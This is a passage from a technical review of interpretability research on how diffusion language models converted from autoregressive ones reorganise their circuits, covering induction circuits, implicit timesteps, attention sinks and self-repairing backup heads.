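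Conversion also produces a working model, so the differences are unlikely to be mere damage. On MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam, Ye and colleagues report scores of 69.5 for Dream and 71.9 for Qwen. DiffuLLaMA comes close to LLaMA-2 but trails it slightly on some benchmarks, according to *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025). But how much a converted model retains from its parent depends partly on the training settings. Ye and colleagues found that too high a learning rate can rapidly degrade the left-to-right knowledge in the starting weights, while too low a rate can keep the model from learning diffusion properly.

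Dream's test scores give a first reason to suspect that it uses new mechanisms on some tasks. It roughly matches Qwen on general benchmarks but is far ahead on puzzles with constraints. Ye and colleagues report that Dream scores 81.0 on Sudoku to Qwen's 21.0, 17.8 to 3.6 on trip planning, and 16.0 to 6.2 on Countdown. LLaDA, which has no autoregressive ancestor, also beats Qwen on all three. One Countdown problem is to make 41 from 81, 84, 82 and 42. Qwen begins with 84 − 81 = 3 and 82 − 42 = 40, which leaves it with 40/3. Dream writes 82 − 81 = 1, then 84 − 1 = 83, then 83 − 42 = 41.

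However, a diffusion model can plan better with much the same circuits, by filling in the easy blanks first. Scores alone can't show whether the circuits changed, so Kong and colleagues compared them.

### Four tasks and a rule for sorting them

Two of their tasks depend mainly on the text to the left of the answer, and two depend on the whole sequence. To sort them, Kong and colleagues measured how much the rest of the sequence helps Dream to predict a target token $x_t$:

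$$\Delta H = H_{\text{Dream}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H_{\text{Dream}}(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

The gap is Dream's uncertainty, measured as entropy, when it has only the tokens before the target, minus its uncertainty when it has every token except the target. If the gap is positive, the extra context lowers that uncertainty and the task counts as global. Otherwise, the task counts as prefix-dominant.

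| Task | Example, with the answer in bold | Entropy, left context only | Entropy, full context | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (the names task) | John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to **Mary** | 3.44 | 4.19 | −0.75 |
| Greater-Than | A film that came out in 1975 became popular in **1976** | 1.47 | 2.27 | −0.80 |
| Countdown | Target: 24. Numbers: 4, 6, 8. Equation: **6 × (8 − 4)** | 1.28 | 0.86 | +0.42 |
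| Semantic Infilling | The chef chopped the **fresh vegetables** and added them to the boiling soup. | 4.27 | 3.67 | +0.60 |

Countdown is global because the parts of the equation depend on one another, even though the target and the numbers all come before it. After "Equation:", a valid answer could open with 6 or with a bracket, as in (8 − 4) × 6. Once "□ × (8 − 4)" is visible, only 6 fits. An autoregressive model has to choose an opening before it has written the rest, so it must either plan the whole equation in advance or choose a correct opening by chance.

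Two tasks have negative gaps, which true probabilities could not produce because extra context cannot increase uncertainty on average. The negative values must come from Dream's estimates, which are more uncertain with the full context than with the prefix alone. Dream also helps to define the categories on which it is then tested. Still, the sorting agrees with what the templates suggest, and the 95% confidence intervals all exclude zero. Semantic Infilling has the widest interval, from 0.20 to 1.03.

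Kong and colleagues used 500 examples on the names task, 500 per model on Countdown, 1,000 on Greater-Than and only 100 on Semantic Infilling. Circuits are easiest to compare on problems that both models solve, because otherwise a difference may only mean that one model gets the answers wrong. This risk is greatest on Countdown, where Dream and Qwen differ so much in ability. But comparing only the problems both models solve would leave out those that Dream can solve and Qwen cannot, where a new planning mechanism would be most useful.

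### Where the work moves

On Countdown, the centre of gravity falls from layer 16.5 in Qwen to 4.8 in Dream, and from 17.1 in LLaMA-2 to 5.3 in DiffuLLaMA. Both drops are nearly twelve layers, in networks of 28 and 32 layers respectively. On the names task, the centre moves slightly later, from 17.5 to 20.4 in the Qwen pair and from 18.2 to 19.8 in the LLaMA pair.

This contrast is the best evidence in the study. The shift to earlier layers depends on the task, and it is almost the same size in two models with different parents. Bidirectional attention gives every position access to the whole text from the first layer, but if this simply made a converted model do everything earlier, the names task should have moved to earlier layers too.

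Greater-Than counts as prefix-dominant, with an answer that depends only on a year to the left and the most negative entropy gap of the four tasks. Its centre of gravity still moves earlier, though less than on the global tasks, so the two categories differ in how far the computation moves.

Kong and colleagues also list the top thirty connections in each model for the names task and Countdown. On Countdown, 28 of Qwen's thirty lie in layer 20 or above, and the other two are in layer 0. Dream has 14 in layers 0 and 1, 16 in layers 21 to 27, and none in between, so its centre of gravity of 4.8 falls between the two groups. Judging by these lists, Dream has gained a second site of activity in the early layers and kept much of the one in the late layers.

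The change in DiffuLLaMA is more complete. On Countdown, 29 of its top 30 connections lie entirely within layers 0 to 6, compared with 11 in LLaMA-2. DiffuLLaMA's remaining connection runs from the last MLP to the output. The two diffusion models thus have similar centres of gravity on Countdown, but their connections are arranged rather differently.

### How much of the old circuit survives

If converted models keep their old circuits only on prefix-dominant tasks, their edge overlap with the parent should be high on those tasks and low on global ones. The table below shows the overlaps that Kong and colleagues report. The numbers of shared connections and components follow from the Jaccard formula, and the top-thirty column comes from matching their lists.

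| Task and pair | Edge overlap | Shared among the top 1,000 connections | Shared among the top 30 connections | Shared among the top 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Qwen and Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 3 | 19 |
| Names, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 20 | 22 |
| Countdown, Qwen and Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 12 | 17 |
| Countdown, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 3 | 15 |

Within each pair, edge overlap is lower on Countdown, as the theory predicts. Overlap on the other task is about 24 times as high in the Qwen pair, but less than 3 times as high in the LLaMA pair. Overlap among the top 100 components hardly differs between the tasks, with the Qwen pair sharing 19 components on one and 17 on the other.

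Semantic Infilling fits worse. Dream's edge overlap with Qwen is higher on this task than on the names task, where Dream is supposed to have kept the old circuit. Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion models abandon inherited pathways on Semantic Infilling, which is a global task, but the case for a new mechanism there has to rest on depth because the overlap measure doesn't support it.

On the names task, DiffuLLaMA has less overall overlap with its parent, LLaMA-2, than Dream has with Qwen. But DiffuLLaMA shares 20 of its top thirty connections with LLaMA-2, which is strong evidence that it kept the core of the old circuit, while Dream shares only three with Qwen. In Qwen, 21 of the top thirty run straight to the output, 18 of them from attention heads. In Dream, only five run to the output, and 19 link one MLP to another. Dream therefore seems to have reorganised its computation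 for the names task as well, in roughly the same layers. This is further evidence that conversion changes computation, and it makes it less likely that prefix-dominant tasks escape the change.

On Countdown, the Qwen pair shows the reverse pattern. Only about 16 of the 1,000 connections are common to both models, but 12 of these appear in both lists of thirty, including the outputs of the MLPs in layers 24 to 27. Dream has replaced nearly all of the weaker connections but kept many of the leading ones, so "abandon" is too strong a word for what happened at the top of the network. The lists describe only part of each model, since even the full 1,000 connections have a faithfulness of about 0.6.

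### Weaker specialists

Kong and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how sharply the 100 highest-scoring components in each model favour particular tokens. They found less specialisation in the converted models, on both prefix-dominant and global tasks.

| Measure | Qwen | Dream | LLaMA-2 | DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: components whose top token is a name | 6.0% | 19.7% | 13.4% | 25.2% |
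| Names: selective amplification, ΔLME (median) | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Names: logit gap (median) | 2.12 | not computed | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Greater-Than: logit gap (mean) | 3.107 | 0.085 | 0.106 | 0.037 |
| Semantic Infilling: logit gap (mean) | 3.050 | 0.042 | 0.100 | 0.076 |

Amplification is easier to interpret as a ratio. When a typical Qwen component has both names and other words among its top tokens, a value of 0.90 means that it gives the average name about 2.5 times the weight of the average non-name. The ratio is almost the same in LLaMA-2, but it is about 1.4 in Dream and 1.05 in DiffuLLaMA, whose typical component gives names barely more weight than other words. Yet more of the components in the diffusion models have a name as their top token. We would expect this pattern if integration is distributed across many components that each give names slightly more weight.

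In LLaMA-2, head 20 of layer 23 points most strongly towards "Sarah", with a probability of 0.004 under the logit lens. The same head in DiffuLLaMA still points towards "Sarah", but with a probability of only 0.0004. Head 21 of layer 26 points towards "Marian" in both models. Both heads have therefore kept their old roles in DiffuLLaMA. Dream has changed more. Two of its representative components on the names task are MLPs that point towards "Browser" and "Kremlin", which are loosely proper nouns but don't help identify who got the toy.

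Much of the contrast between the autoregressive and diffusion models comes from Qwen. On Greater-Than, the logit gap falls from 3.107 in Qwen to 0.085 in Dream, a factor of about 36. But LLaMA-2, which is also autoregressive, has a gap of only 0.106, much closer to the diffusion models' gaps than to Qwen's. Converting LLaMA-2 to DiffuLLaMA lowers the gap to 0.037, but the difference between the two autoregressive parents is far larger. On Semantic Infilling, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA are even closer. DiffuLLaMA has a slightly smaller gap, which suggests it is more diffuse than its parent, but also a slightly lower entropy (2.263 against 2.267), which suggests it is sharper.

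Qwen's entropy on Greater-Than is consistent with its large average gap coming from a few specialised components among many unspecialised ones. The mean entropy of its top 100 components is 2.171, close to the maximum of 2.303 for ten equally likely tokens, so most of these components must spread their probability almost evenly across the ten tokens. If six components put all their probability on one token and the other 94 spread it evenly, the mean would be 2.164, almost exactly the reported figure. The same calculation for Dream gives less than one component with all its probability on one token.

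Those specialists also have unusually large logits. On Greater-Than, the layer 26 MLP has a mean logit of 198 in Qwen and 7.6 in Dream. Conversion has clearly changed that component, but part of the fall in the logit gap may be due to scale.

For Countdown, Kong and colleagues rely on examples of individual components. Qwen's layer 25 MLP strongly favours the digit 3, while Dream has several components that respond moderately to many digits. Their examples don't support their description of DiffuLLaMA as an intermediate case with weaker numerical associations than its parent, LLaMA-2. DiffuLLaMA's strongest example has a mean logit of 12.3 and favours the digits 0, 1 and 2, while LLaMA-2's strongest has a mean logit of 6.2 and favours the word "pick". In these examples, only Qwen and Dream show a sharp numerical specialist being replaced by a broader group of components.

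Fifteen of DiffuLLaMA's top thirty connections on Countdown start from the same component, the MLP in layer 1. Such a hub is hard to reconcile with a computation in which no component is decisive, because many later heads may depend on the signal it broadcasts. The logit lens gives little indication of what the hub does. The hub's top token under the lens is the word fragment "sierp" in both LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA, on the names task as well as on Countdown.

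### Flatter early layers

Kong and colleagues separately examined the early layers, where the converted models do much of their computation for Countdown. Here they use "neuron" to mean a single number in the residual stream at one layer. For each neuron, they found the tokens that activate it most and used an automated method to label what those tokens have in common.

In layers 0 to 4 of LLaMA-2, the most common neuron label is "descriptive adjectives" on the names task, covering 2,821 neurons, and "numerical values or quantities" on Countdown, covering 1,012. The early layers therefore seem to change their focus with the task. In DiffuLLaMA, the most common label covers only 193 neurons on the names task and 207 on Countdown. The counts across all categories are also more even in the diffusion models, with a standard deviation of 203, compared with 370 in the autoregressive ones. Kong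 and colleagues conclude that the early layers of diffusion models do more of the computation without dividing it among specialised neurons.

The labels are not very believable. DiffuLLaMA's most common label on Countdown is "synonyms for happiness or joy", although the prompts consist of numbers and a few fixed words. LLaMA-2's thousands of adjective neurons are just as puzzling on a task whose template contains no descriptive adjectives. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that automated labels are noisy and use only the distribution of the counts. This is reasonable to a point, because neurons in a large group with the same wrong label probably still respond to similar tokens. But a method that produces labels this far from the text could also create large groups as an artifact, so the neuron counts add only modest support for reorganisation.

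Attention patterns provide independent evidence of dispersal. In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues found that attention in autoregressive models converges on a fixed sink, a position that draws attention regardless of content. Masked diffusion models instead spread attention over several anchor positions, which shift between layers and between denoising steps. This spread differs from the one in the circuit results because it concerns the positions a head reads from, not how many heads matter. A single decisive head could read from many positions. But the finding doesn't rely on attribution scores or the logit lens, so the weaknesses of those methods can't explain it.

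### What breaks when the components go

Kong and colleagues also ran two ablations to test whether the parts they had identified matter.

On the names task, deleting the connections that the autoregressive and diffusion circuits share reduced accuracy to 28.1%. Deleting an equal number of randomly chosen connections that the circuits do not share left accuracy at 92.4%, with a variation of 1.2 points over five random draws. The researchers take this to mean that the shared connections form the functional core of the circuit, even though the edge overlap in the Qwen pair is only 0.193.

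The control makes this a good test of whether the shared connections matter more than the others, but it is less clear whether they form the core of the names circuit in particular. A model that had only lost track of which name occurs twice could still guess between "John" and "Mary" and be right about half the time. An accuracy of 28.1% is well below that, so the deletion probably destroyed something more general, such as the ability to output either name. Some of the shared connections may perform basic functions that both models need for many tasks.

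An ablation experiment on Countdown tested whether a diffusion model needs the early layers to which its computation seems to have moved. Setting the outputs of the top-ranked heads and MLP dimensions in layers 2 to 8 to zero reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%. Ablating the same number of random dimensions, or of components in layers 16 to 24, left accuracy at 89.4%.

This result shows that the diffusion model depends on those early-layer components, so their scores are not just an artefact of the measurement. It is weaker evidence that conversion made the early layers more important, because Kong and colleagues report the test only for the diffusion model. An autoregressive model might also fail if it lost its most important components in layers 2 to 8. To show a change, they would need to run the same ablation on the autoregressive parent and find a smaller drop.

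The intact model's accuracy of 91.2% is also far above the 16.0 that Ye and colleagues report for Dream on Countdown. This may be partly because Kong and colleagues' template has three numbers to combine, while the problem with the target of 41 has four. So it is uncertain whether the early layers matter as much on harder problems.

### Task compatibility

Kong and colleagues explain the pattern by hypothesising that training reshapes a model's internals "only as deeply as the task demands". On this account, conversion preserves an inherited circuit where it still suits the task, and creates new early-layer processing where the task exceeds what left-to-right computation can do.

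The training loss makes this reorganisation somewhat plausible. If the blank comes after "John gave a toy to", the circuit inherited from the parent model already fills it correctly, so the loss puts little pressure on the model to change that circuit. But when the blank is at the start of "□ × (8 − 4)", the evidence is to its right, in tokens the parent model could not attend to from that position. No inherited circuit can use this evidence directly, so the model has to learn something new. Because the later tokens are available from the first layer onwards, the model can start combining them with the target in its earliest layers.

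Task compatibility would better explain where computation moves than why specialisation is lost. The inherited name heads worked well before conversion, and the names task gives the model no obvious reason to weaken them, but they still weaken. The loss needs a separate explanation, and one candidate is the variety of inputs that random masking produces.

The hypothesis also allows a converted model to resemble its parent most of the time. Goel and colleagues compared whole layers on ordinary text and found that Dream still behaves much like an autoregressive model, which is compatible with a reorganisation confined to certain tasks. A stricter test would use many tasks with different entropy gaps and check whether the centre of gravity moves further as the gap grows. Four tasks are too few to establish this relationship, and Greater-Than already departs from it.

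Kong and colleagues place similar limits on their claims. They tested four controlled benchmarks and don't know whether the pattern extends to open-ended language or longer chains of reasoning. Their method examines only the most influential pathways and leaves out other relevant computation. They also don't separate the effect of the new objective from that of the step-by-step generation or the extra training data.

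## The case that diffusion models form sharp circuits of their own

Kong and colleagues studied converted models, in which any new mechanism has to develop from an old one. A diffusion model trained from scratch inherits no specialised components, so it shows more clearly what masked training produces by itself. Catruna and Radoi trained small models of this kind and found that they learn a compact circuit for copying, in which each group of heads has an identifiable role. Their results support the view that a diffusion objective lets a circuit use text on both sides of a blank while its parts remain specialised.

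### Copying random tokens

Catruna and Radoi trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models with matching architectures of one to three layers. The models have attention heads but no MLPs, which makes it practical to trace a computation through the weights.

The test uses a string of random tokens that appears twice, such as "lamp seven grey oak … lamp seven □ oak". Grammar, meaning and word frequency don't help, so a model can only recover "grey" by finding the same place in the other copy. In an autoregressive model, induction heads find that place. Catruna and Radoi report scores in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability, and four nats to about 55.

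The circuit has two stages. In the first layer, one head attends to the token just before its own position, and another to the token just after. These previous-token and next-token heads write what they find into the residual stream. In the example, the relevant positions then hold this information:

| Position | Own token | Written by the previous-token head | Written by the next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
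| "seven", first copy | seven | lamp | grey |
| "grey", first copy | grey | seven | oak |
| The blank | mask | seven | oak |

In a later layer, four or five induction heads compare the blank with the other positions. Some match on the left neighbour and others on the right. Both kinds attend to "grey", which has the same neighbours as the blank, and copy it to the blank.

An ordinary induction head needs less preparation because it works from the second "seven" and can form its query from that token's own embedding. Only the key depends on an earlier head, and a replication reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found that this key-side connection contributes most to the match. A masked diffusion model has to form its query at the blank. Every blank has the same embedding, so a query built from the embedding alone couldn't distinguish a blank after "seven" from a blank after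 "lamp". Earlier heads first have to copy information about the neighbouring tokens into the blank's position, so both the query and the key depend on the first layer.

This problem may not arise in every diffusion model. Dream predicts each blank from the vector one position to the left, as did the autoregressive model it was built from. If the token there is visible, its embedding can supply the query, and an inherited induction head could keep working with little change. The circuit Catruna and Radoi describe is therefore a better guide to what researchers might find in LLaDA than in Dream.

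### Checking the circuit

Because the residual stream is a sum, the attention logit from a blank $b$ to a source position $s$ splits into separate terms:

$$\ell(b,s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{u}\sum_{v}\left(W_Q\, r_u(b)\right)^\top \left(W_K\, r_v(s)\right)$$

Here $r_u(b)$ is what source $u$ writes at the blank, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices, and $d$ is the head's dimension. The sources are the token embedding, the positional embedding and each first-layer head. If the account of the circuit is right, the largest term should have the same neighbour head as both $u$ and $v$.

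That term is the largest in all the selected induction heads across six diffusion models. It contributes between 2.7 and 8.3 to the logit, and every other term stays below 2.4. The six models cover two depths, with three training runs at each. The repeated runs matter because a circuit found in one network might be an accident of its random starting weights.

The copying step is less clear-cut. Catruna and Radoi examined one representative induction head and found that attending to a token tends to raise that token's score at the blank. But the copied token gets the highest score in the full vocabulary for only about one source token in five. This head therefore seems to supply only part of the answer, and other heads add to it. The circuit is sharp in that its heads have clear roles, but somewhat less sharp in how much any one head determines the output.

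Ablation confirms that the models depend on these heads. Without them, the two-layer models' score falls by about 2 nats, which means the probability of the right token drops to about a seventh of what it was. The intact models score a little over 4 nats, so about half the score remains, and the ablated heads can't be the only part of the model that contributes to it.

### Better access, weaker copying

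The circuit works just as well when the intact copy comes after the blank as when it comes before. The scores for the two directions are 4.13 and 4.07 nats. Of the two models, only the diffusion model can copy from later text, because the autoregressive model's causal mask makes this impossible.

A fair comparison between the two kinds of model has to give them the same evidence. Catruna and Radoi therefore also tested the diffusion models with only the left context visible, which is all that an autoregressive model ever sees:

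| Model | Visible context | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Left only | 3.46 |
| Diffusion | Left only | 2.23 |
| Diffusion | Both sides | 4.39 |

When both models are given only the text to the left, the autoregressive model is ahead by 1.23 nats, a factor of about 3.4. The diffusion model overtakes it only when it is also given the text to the right. The diffusion model's score with both sides visible is almost exactly double its score with one, as if each neighbour contributed a little over 2 nats through a separate route.

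The diffusion model's advantage therefore comes from access to more of the text, since its one-sided mechanism is weaker than the autoregressive model's. The training objectives may explain why. An autoregressive model is trained to copy from the left at every position. A diffusion model is trained on random patterns of masks, which seldom hide everything to the right of a blank, and it has to divide its few heads between the two sides.

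This result can be reconciled with Kong and colleagues' finding that conversion weakens specialists, because the specialists Catruna and Radoi found respond more weakly than their autoregressive counterparts to the same left-hand context. The scores also measure how well each model copies, and a model could copy well with few heads or with many. So the experiment is good evidence that a diffusion model can form a specialised circuit, but the scores don't establish that the circuit is as concentrated as the one in a matched autoregressive model.

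### The implicit timestep

The same small models also compute a quantity that describes the whole sequence. Masked diffusion models usually receive no explicit signal of how far denoising has progressed, but they could infer it from the fraction of tokens still masked. Catruna and Radoi call this inferred quantity an implicit timestep.

Induction depends on the tokens near the blank and hardly at all on the rest of the context. In the two-layer models, masking more and more of the context while protecting the two nearest tokens on each side of the blank raised the induction score slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71 nats at 90% masking. Masking the nearby tokens instead cut the score to about 0.5 nats.

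Catruna and Radoi trained a linear probe to test whether the models represent the masked fraction. The probe is a simple formula that predicts the fraction from the residual stream at a single position, and its $R^2$ is the share of the variation it explains. At the input embeddings, $R^2$ was about zero, because one token does not indicate how many others are masked. After the first attention layer, it was 0.82 to 0.91 in all six models, at both masked and visible positions. A single head could produce this signal by attending evenly to every position, since its output would then be an average in which the mask token's share equals the masked fraction.

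A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so two further experiments tested whether the masked fraction affects the model's predictions. In the first, the researchers kept the text around a blank fixed and masked only distant positions. The model became less certain about the blank, and its entropy rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. In the second, they took the part of the residual stream that encodes the masked fraction from a heavily masked run and patched it into a lightly masked one. This recovered 13% to 88% of the entropy gap between the two runs, about 40% on average. A random change of the same size had little effect.

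The patch reproduces most of the effect of heavy masking in one model and very little of it in another. Catruna and Radoi patched only the predicted position after the first layer, so later layers could still work out the true masking fraction from the other positions. The effect may therefore be larger than they measured.

The implicit timestep is distributed over positions, since every token's vector carries it, whereas the induction circuit depends on a few tokens near the blank and their match elsewhere. The timestep may still not be distributed over components, because a single head could write the masked fraction to every position.

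The implicit timestep also exists in large models. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks as probes on LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA, and on Dream. The probes predicted how far denoising had progressed with an $R^2$ above 0.5 at every layer. The result is weaker than in the small models, even though these probes were more flexible.

They then tried to change the model's estimate. They averaged the residual stream over many examples at each stage of denoising, and replaced the average for the current stage with the average for another:

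$$\tilde h = h - \mu_{\text{current}} + \mu_{\text{target}}$$

At layer 29 of LLaDA-1.5, moving the signal towards a later stage made the model more confident, and moving it towards an earlier stage made it less confident. Random changes of the same size produced no consistent trend and had about half the overall effect on the predictions. Changes in early layers mostly failed. When Rulli and colleagues altered the signal at layer 6, later layers had largely restored it by the end of the network, which fits the partial recovery in the small models.

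In most layers, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variation between stages, so the signal is simple. But the experiments don't identify which heads or MLPs compute it. In a large model, a few specialised components could compute the implicit timestep, or many could each contribute a little. The repeated restoration suggests that at least several layers take part.

### Specialists in larger models

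Catruna and Radoi's models have little in common with LLaDA and Dream beyond the type of objective. They have at most three layers, no MLPs, and simplified weights without the usual normalisation steps. Testing them on random tokens is also far cleaner than testing on natural language, where a model can often guess a repeated word from its meaning. Catruna and Radoi leave open whether the same circuit underlies learning from context in ordinary text.

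The count of four or five heads in a network of two or three layers is particularly unlikely to carry over to an 8-billion-parameter one. Ordinary autoregressive models with 1.7 billion parameters use 13 to 15 induction heads to copy random sequences of 128 tokens, according to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026). If copying spreads over more heads as autoregressive models grow, it could do the same in diffusion models.

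There is better reason to expect specialised roles of some kind to survive. BERT, which predates the current diffusion models by years, was trained on masked tokens with bidirectional attention. In 2019, researchers found heads in it that track grammatical relations, a result that *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reviews. BERT is an imperfect precedent because its masking rate was fixed, but it shows that training a model to fill in blanks does not prevent heads from specialising.

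The most direct evidence at scale comes from Jeon and Ham (2026), in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*. They ranked the attention heads in LLaDA-8B by how far away each one attends on average. The rankings barely changed from one text to another, with an average correlation of 0.94 across 700 samples.

Jeon and Ham next tested whether these stable patterns matter. In one run they zeroed the outputs of the quarter of heads in each layer with the longest reach, and in another, the quarter with the shortest. The task was to fill a blank in the middle of a synthetic document, with the evidence for the answer at varying distances on either side. Removing the long-range heads did much more damage, especially when the evidence was far away. When they removed the long-range heads from one layer at a time, the damage varied a good deal by layer. Dream and LLaDA-1.5 showed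 similar trends.

The comparison is well controlled, because both runs removed equal numbers of heads from the same layers. However, it establishes a division of labour only between large groups of heads. LLaDA has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each group contains 256 of these 1,024 heads. A dozen heads might account for nearly all of a group's effect, or all 256 might contribute. Dai and colleagues found more specialised heads in large diffusion models, called retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant words in the context, but a head can attend to the right words without being decisive for the model's output.

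Heads must also keep their roles as the text fills in, or a circuit identified at one step would not exist at the next. In *SparseD*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that each head in LLaDA-1.5 and Dream has its own attention pattern, which stays much the same during denoising. They sped up generation with negligible loss of accuracy by computing each head's most important connections once and reusing them for the remaining steps. *Step-dLLM* (2026), however, reports that patterns were highly consistent within steps 29 to 31 and within steps 39 to 41 but drifted over the whole run, and that links that were unimportant early on could become important later. A head could still keep its role while its connections change, for example by always attending to the matching neighbour, wherever that is.

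### Features, channels and sinks

Researchers have also looked for specialised features instead of specialised heads. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction is a feature, which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on Dream and LLaDA and found interpretable features that change the generated text when strengthened.

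Steering often worked better on Dream than on Qwen. At the last layer, Dream scored 0.38 on a combined measure of effect and fluency, and Qwen scored −0.02. But Dream was steered at each of 30 denoising steps, while Qwen was steered in a single left-to-right pass, so the gap may reflect the number of opportunities to intervene. The method is also designed to produce sparse features. A sharp feature shows that the model represents a concept cleanly, but many heads and MLPs could still have contributed to it.

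How widely such features spread depends on which diffusion loss the model uses. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, compared MDLM and SEDD, two diffusion models of 124 million parameters with the same architecture and data but different losses. For each attribute of a text, they measured how strongly each feature $j$ separates the two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and called this $d_j$. They then estimated the effective number of features involved:

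$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j d_j\right)^2}{\sum_j d_j^2}$$

The measure of how many features an attribute is spread over is 10 when ten features are equally strong and near 1 when a single feature dominates. MDLM is a diffusion model trained with the masked loss, while SEDD uses an alternative loss based on ratios of probabilities. SEDD spread sentiment over 2.6 times as many features as MDLM and formality over 2.2 times as many, but topic was more concentrated in SEDD than in MDLM. Because the two diffusion models differ this much, and in opposite directions for different attributes, it is hard to argue that diffusion training in itself makes representations diffuse.

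*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a "super-outlier" in the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, a single activation channel with extremely large values. Removing it makes the whole model collapse. This is an extreme form of concentration, but it isn't a specialised circuit, because removing a channel that every later layer relies on would ruin any task.

The evidence on attention sinks, the few tokens that absorb most of a model's attention, suggests instead that large diffusion models are more distributed than autoregressive ones. An autoregressive model typically fails if researchers block attention to its sinks. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) blocked the sinks in LLaDA, Dream and a multimodal model derived from LLaDA, and performance fell only slightly. They suggest that these models are robust partly because decoding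 commits only to the most confident predictions, and partly because bidirectional attention gives information other routes between tokens.

Large diffusion models also handle heavy masking worse than Catruna and Radoi's small ones. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) found that appending many mask tokens can seriously impair a model's use of its context, at least in models trained from scratch. In the small models, copying survived 90% masking as long as the neighbours of the blank stayed visible. The implicit timestep might explain part of the difference. Extra masks raise the masked fraction, which made the small models' predictions less certain even when the nearby text was unchanged. Researchers could test this by adding masks to LLaDA's input, resetting the timestep signal to its value before the masks were added, and checking whether the model's use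 of context recovers.

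## The case that autoregressive models are distributed too

The claim that diffusion training spreads a computation out assumes that autoregressive models keep it concentrated. Much of the support for that assumption comes from the names-task circuit in GPT-2 small. Later work on the same circuit and on larger models has weakened the assumption. Autoregressive models often have several ways to reach an answer, and often still get it right after losing parts that seemed essential. The two kinds of model may therefore differ only in how widely they spread a computation.

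### The circuit for names, head by head

Wang and colleagues sorted the circuit's 26 heads into seven classes. The table shows what each class does with the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to".

| Class | Acts at | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "and" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Induction heads | second "John" | Attend to "and", and signal where the first "John" was |
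| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | Attend to the first "John", and signal that the name repeats |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | Read those signals and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | final "to" | Attend to a name and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | final "to" | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

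Eight of the heads are backups, so the main circuit has only 18. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other attention heads with averages and left the MLPs intact, the model kept 87% of its margin in favour of the right name.

Wang and colleagues also tested the signals between the classes. The S-inhibition heads pass on which name repeats and where it first occurred, and the position matters more. When the induction and duplicate-token heads were given a false position, the margin fell at least 88% as much as it did when the S-inhibition heads were altered directly. The position signal therefore seems to originate in the induction and duplicate-token heads, which is consistent with the account.

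If the circuit works by discarding the repeated name, the model should make more mistakes when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. Still, the circuit is among the best examples of a few components with identifiable roles.

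### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. Before the knockout, four of these had behaved much like name movers, but two had attended equally to both names, one had favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. So at least half of the backups were not simply spare copies of the heads they replaced.

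The circuit was still incomplete after the backup heads were added. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's margin and the full model's as much as 3.09 apart, compared with a margin of 3.56 for the intact model. The model evidently had other ways to do the task that the 26-head circuit did not include.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group alone, as we would expect if one group covers for the other. The backups were already somewhat active before the name movers were removed, though, contributing 0.57 to the margin.

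Gong and colleagues' method ranks heads by how much more damage their removal does once the name movers are gone. Given a random backup head and a random other head, it ranks the backup higher 94% of the time. EAP-IG, applied to the intact model, does so only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This affects the comparison with diffusion models because Kong and colleagues used EAP-IG for their circuit maps. An autoregressive model could have many backup heads and its map could still be compact.

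The method also works outside GPT-2, though the results are weaker. In eight other models, adding the heads it selected to an incomplete induction circuit helped more than adding random heads. But adding the selected heads helped more than adding the model's next-best induction heads in only five of the eight.

### Self-repair across layers

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, which ruled dropout out as a general explanation. They removed whole attention layers while the model recalled facts. In one example, removing layer 18's attention made layer 20's attention contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs that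 normally lower the top token's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

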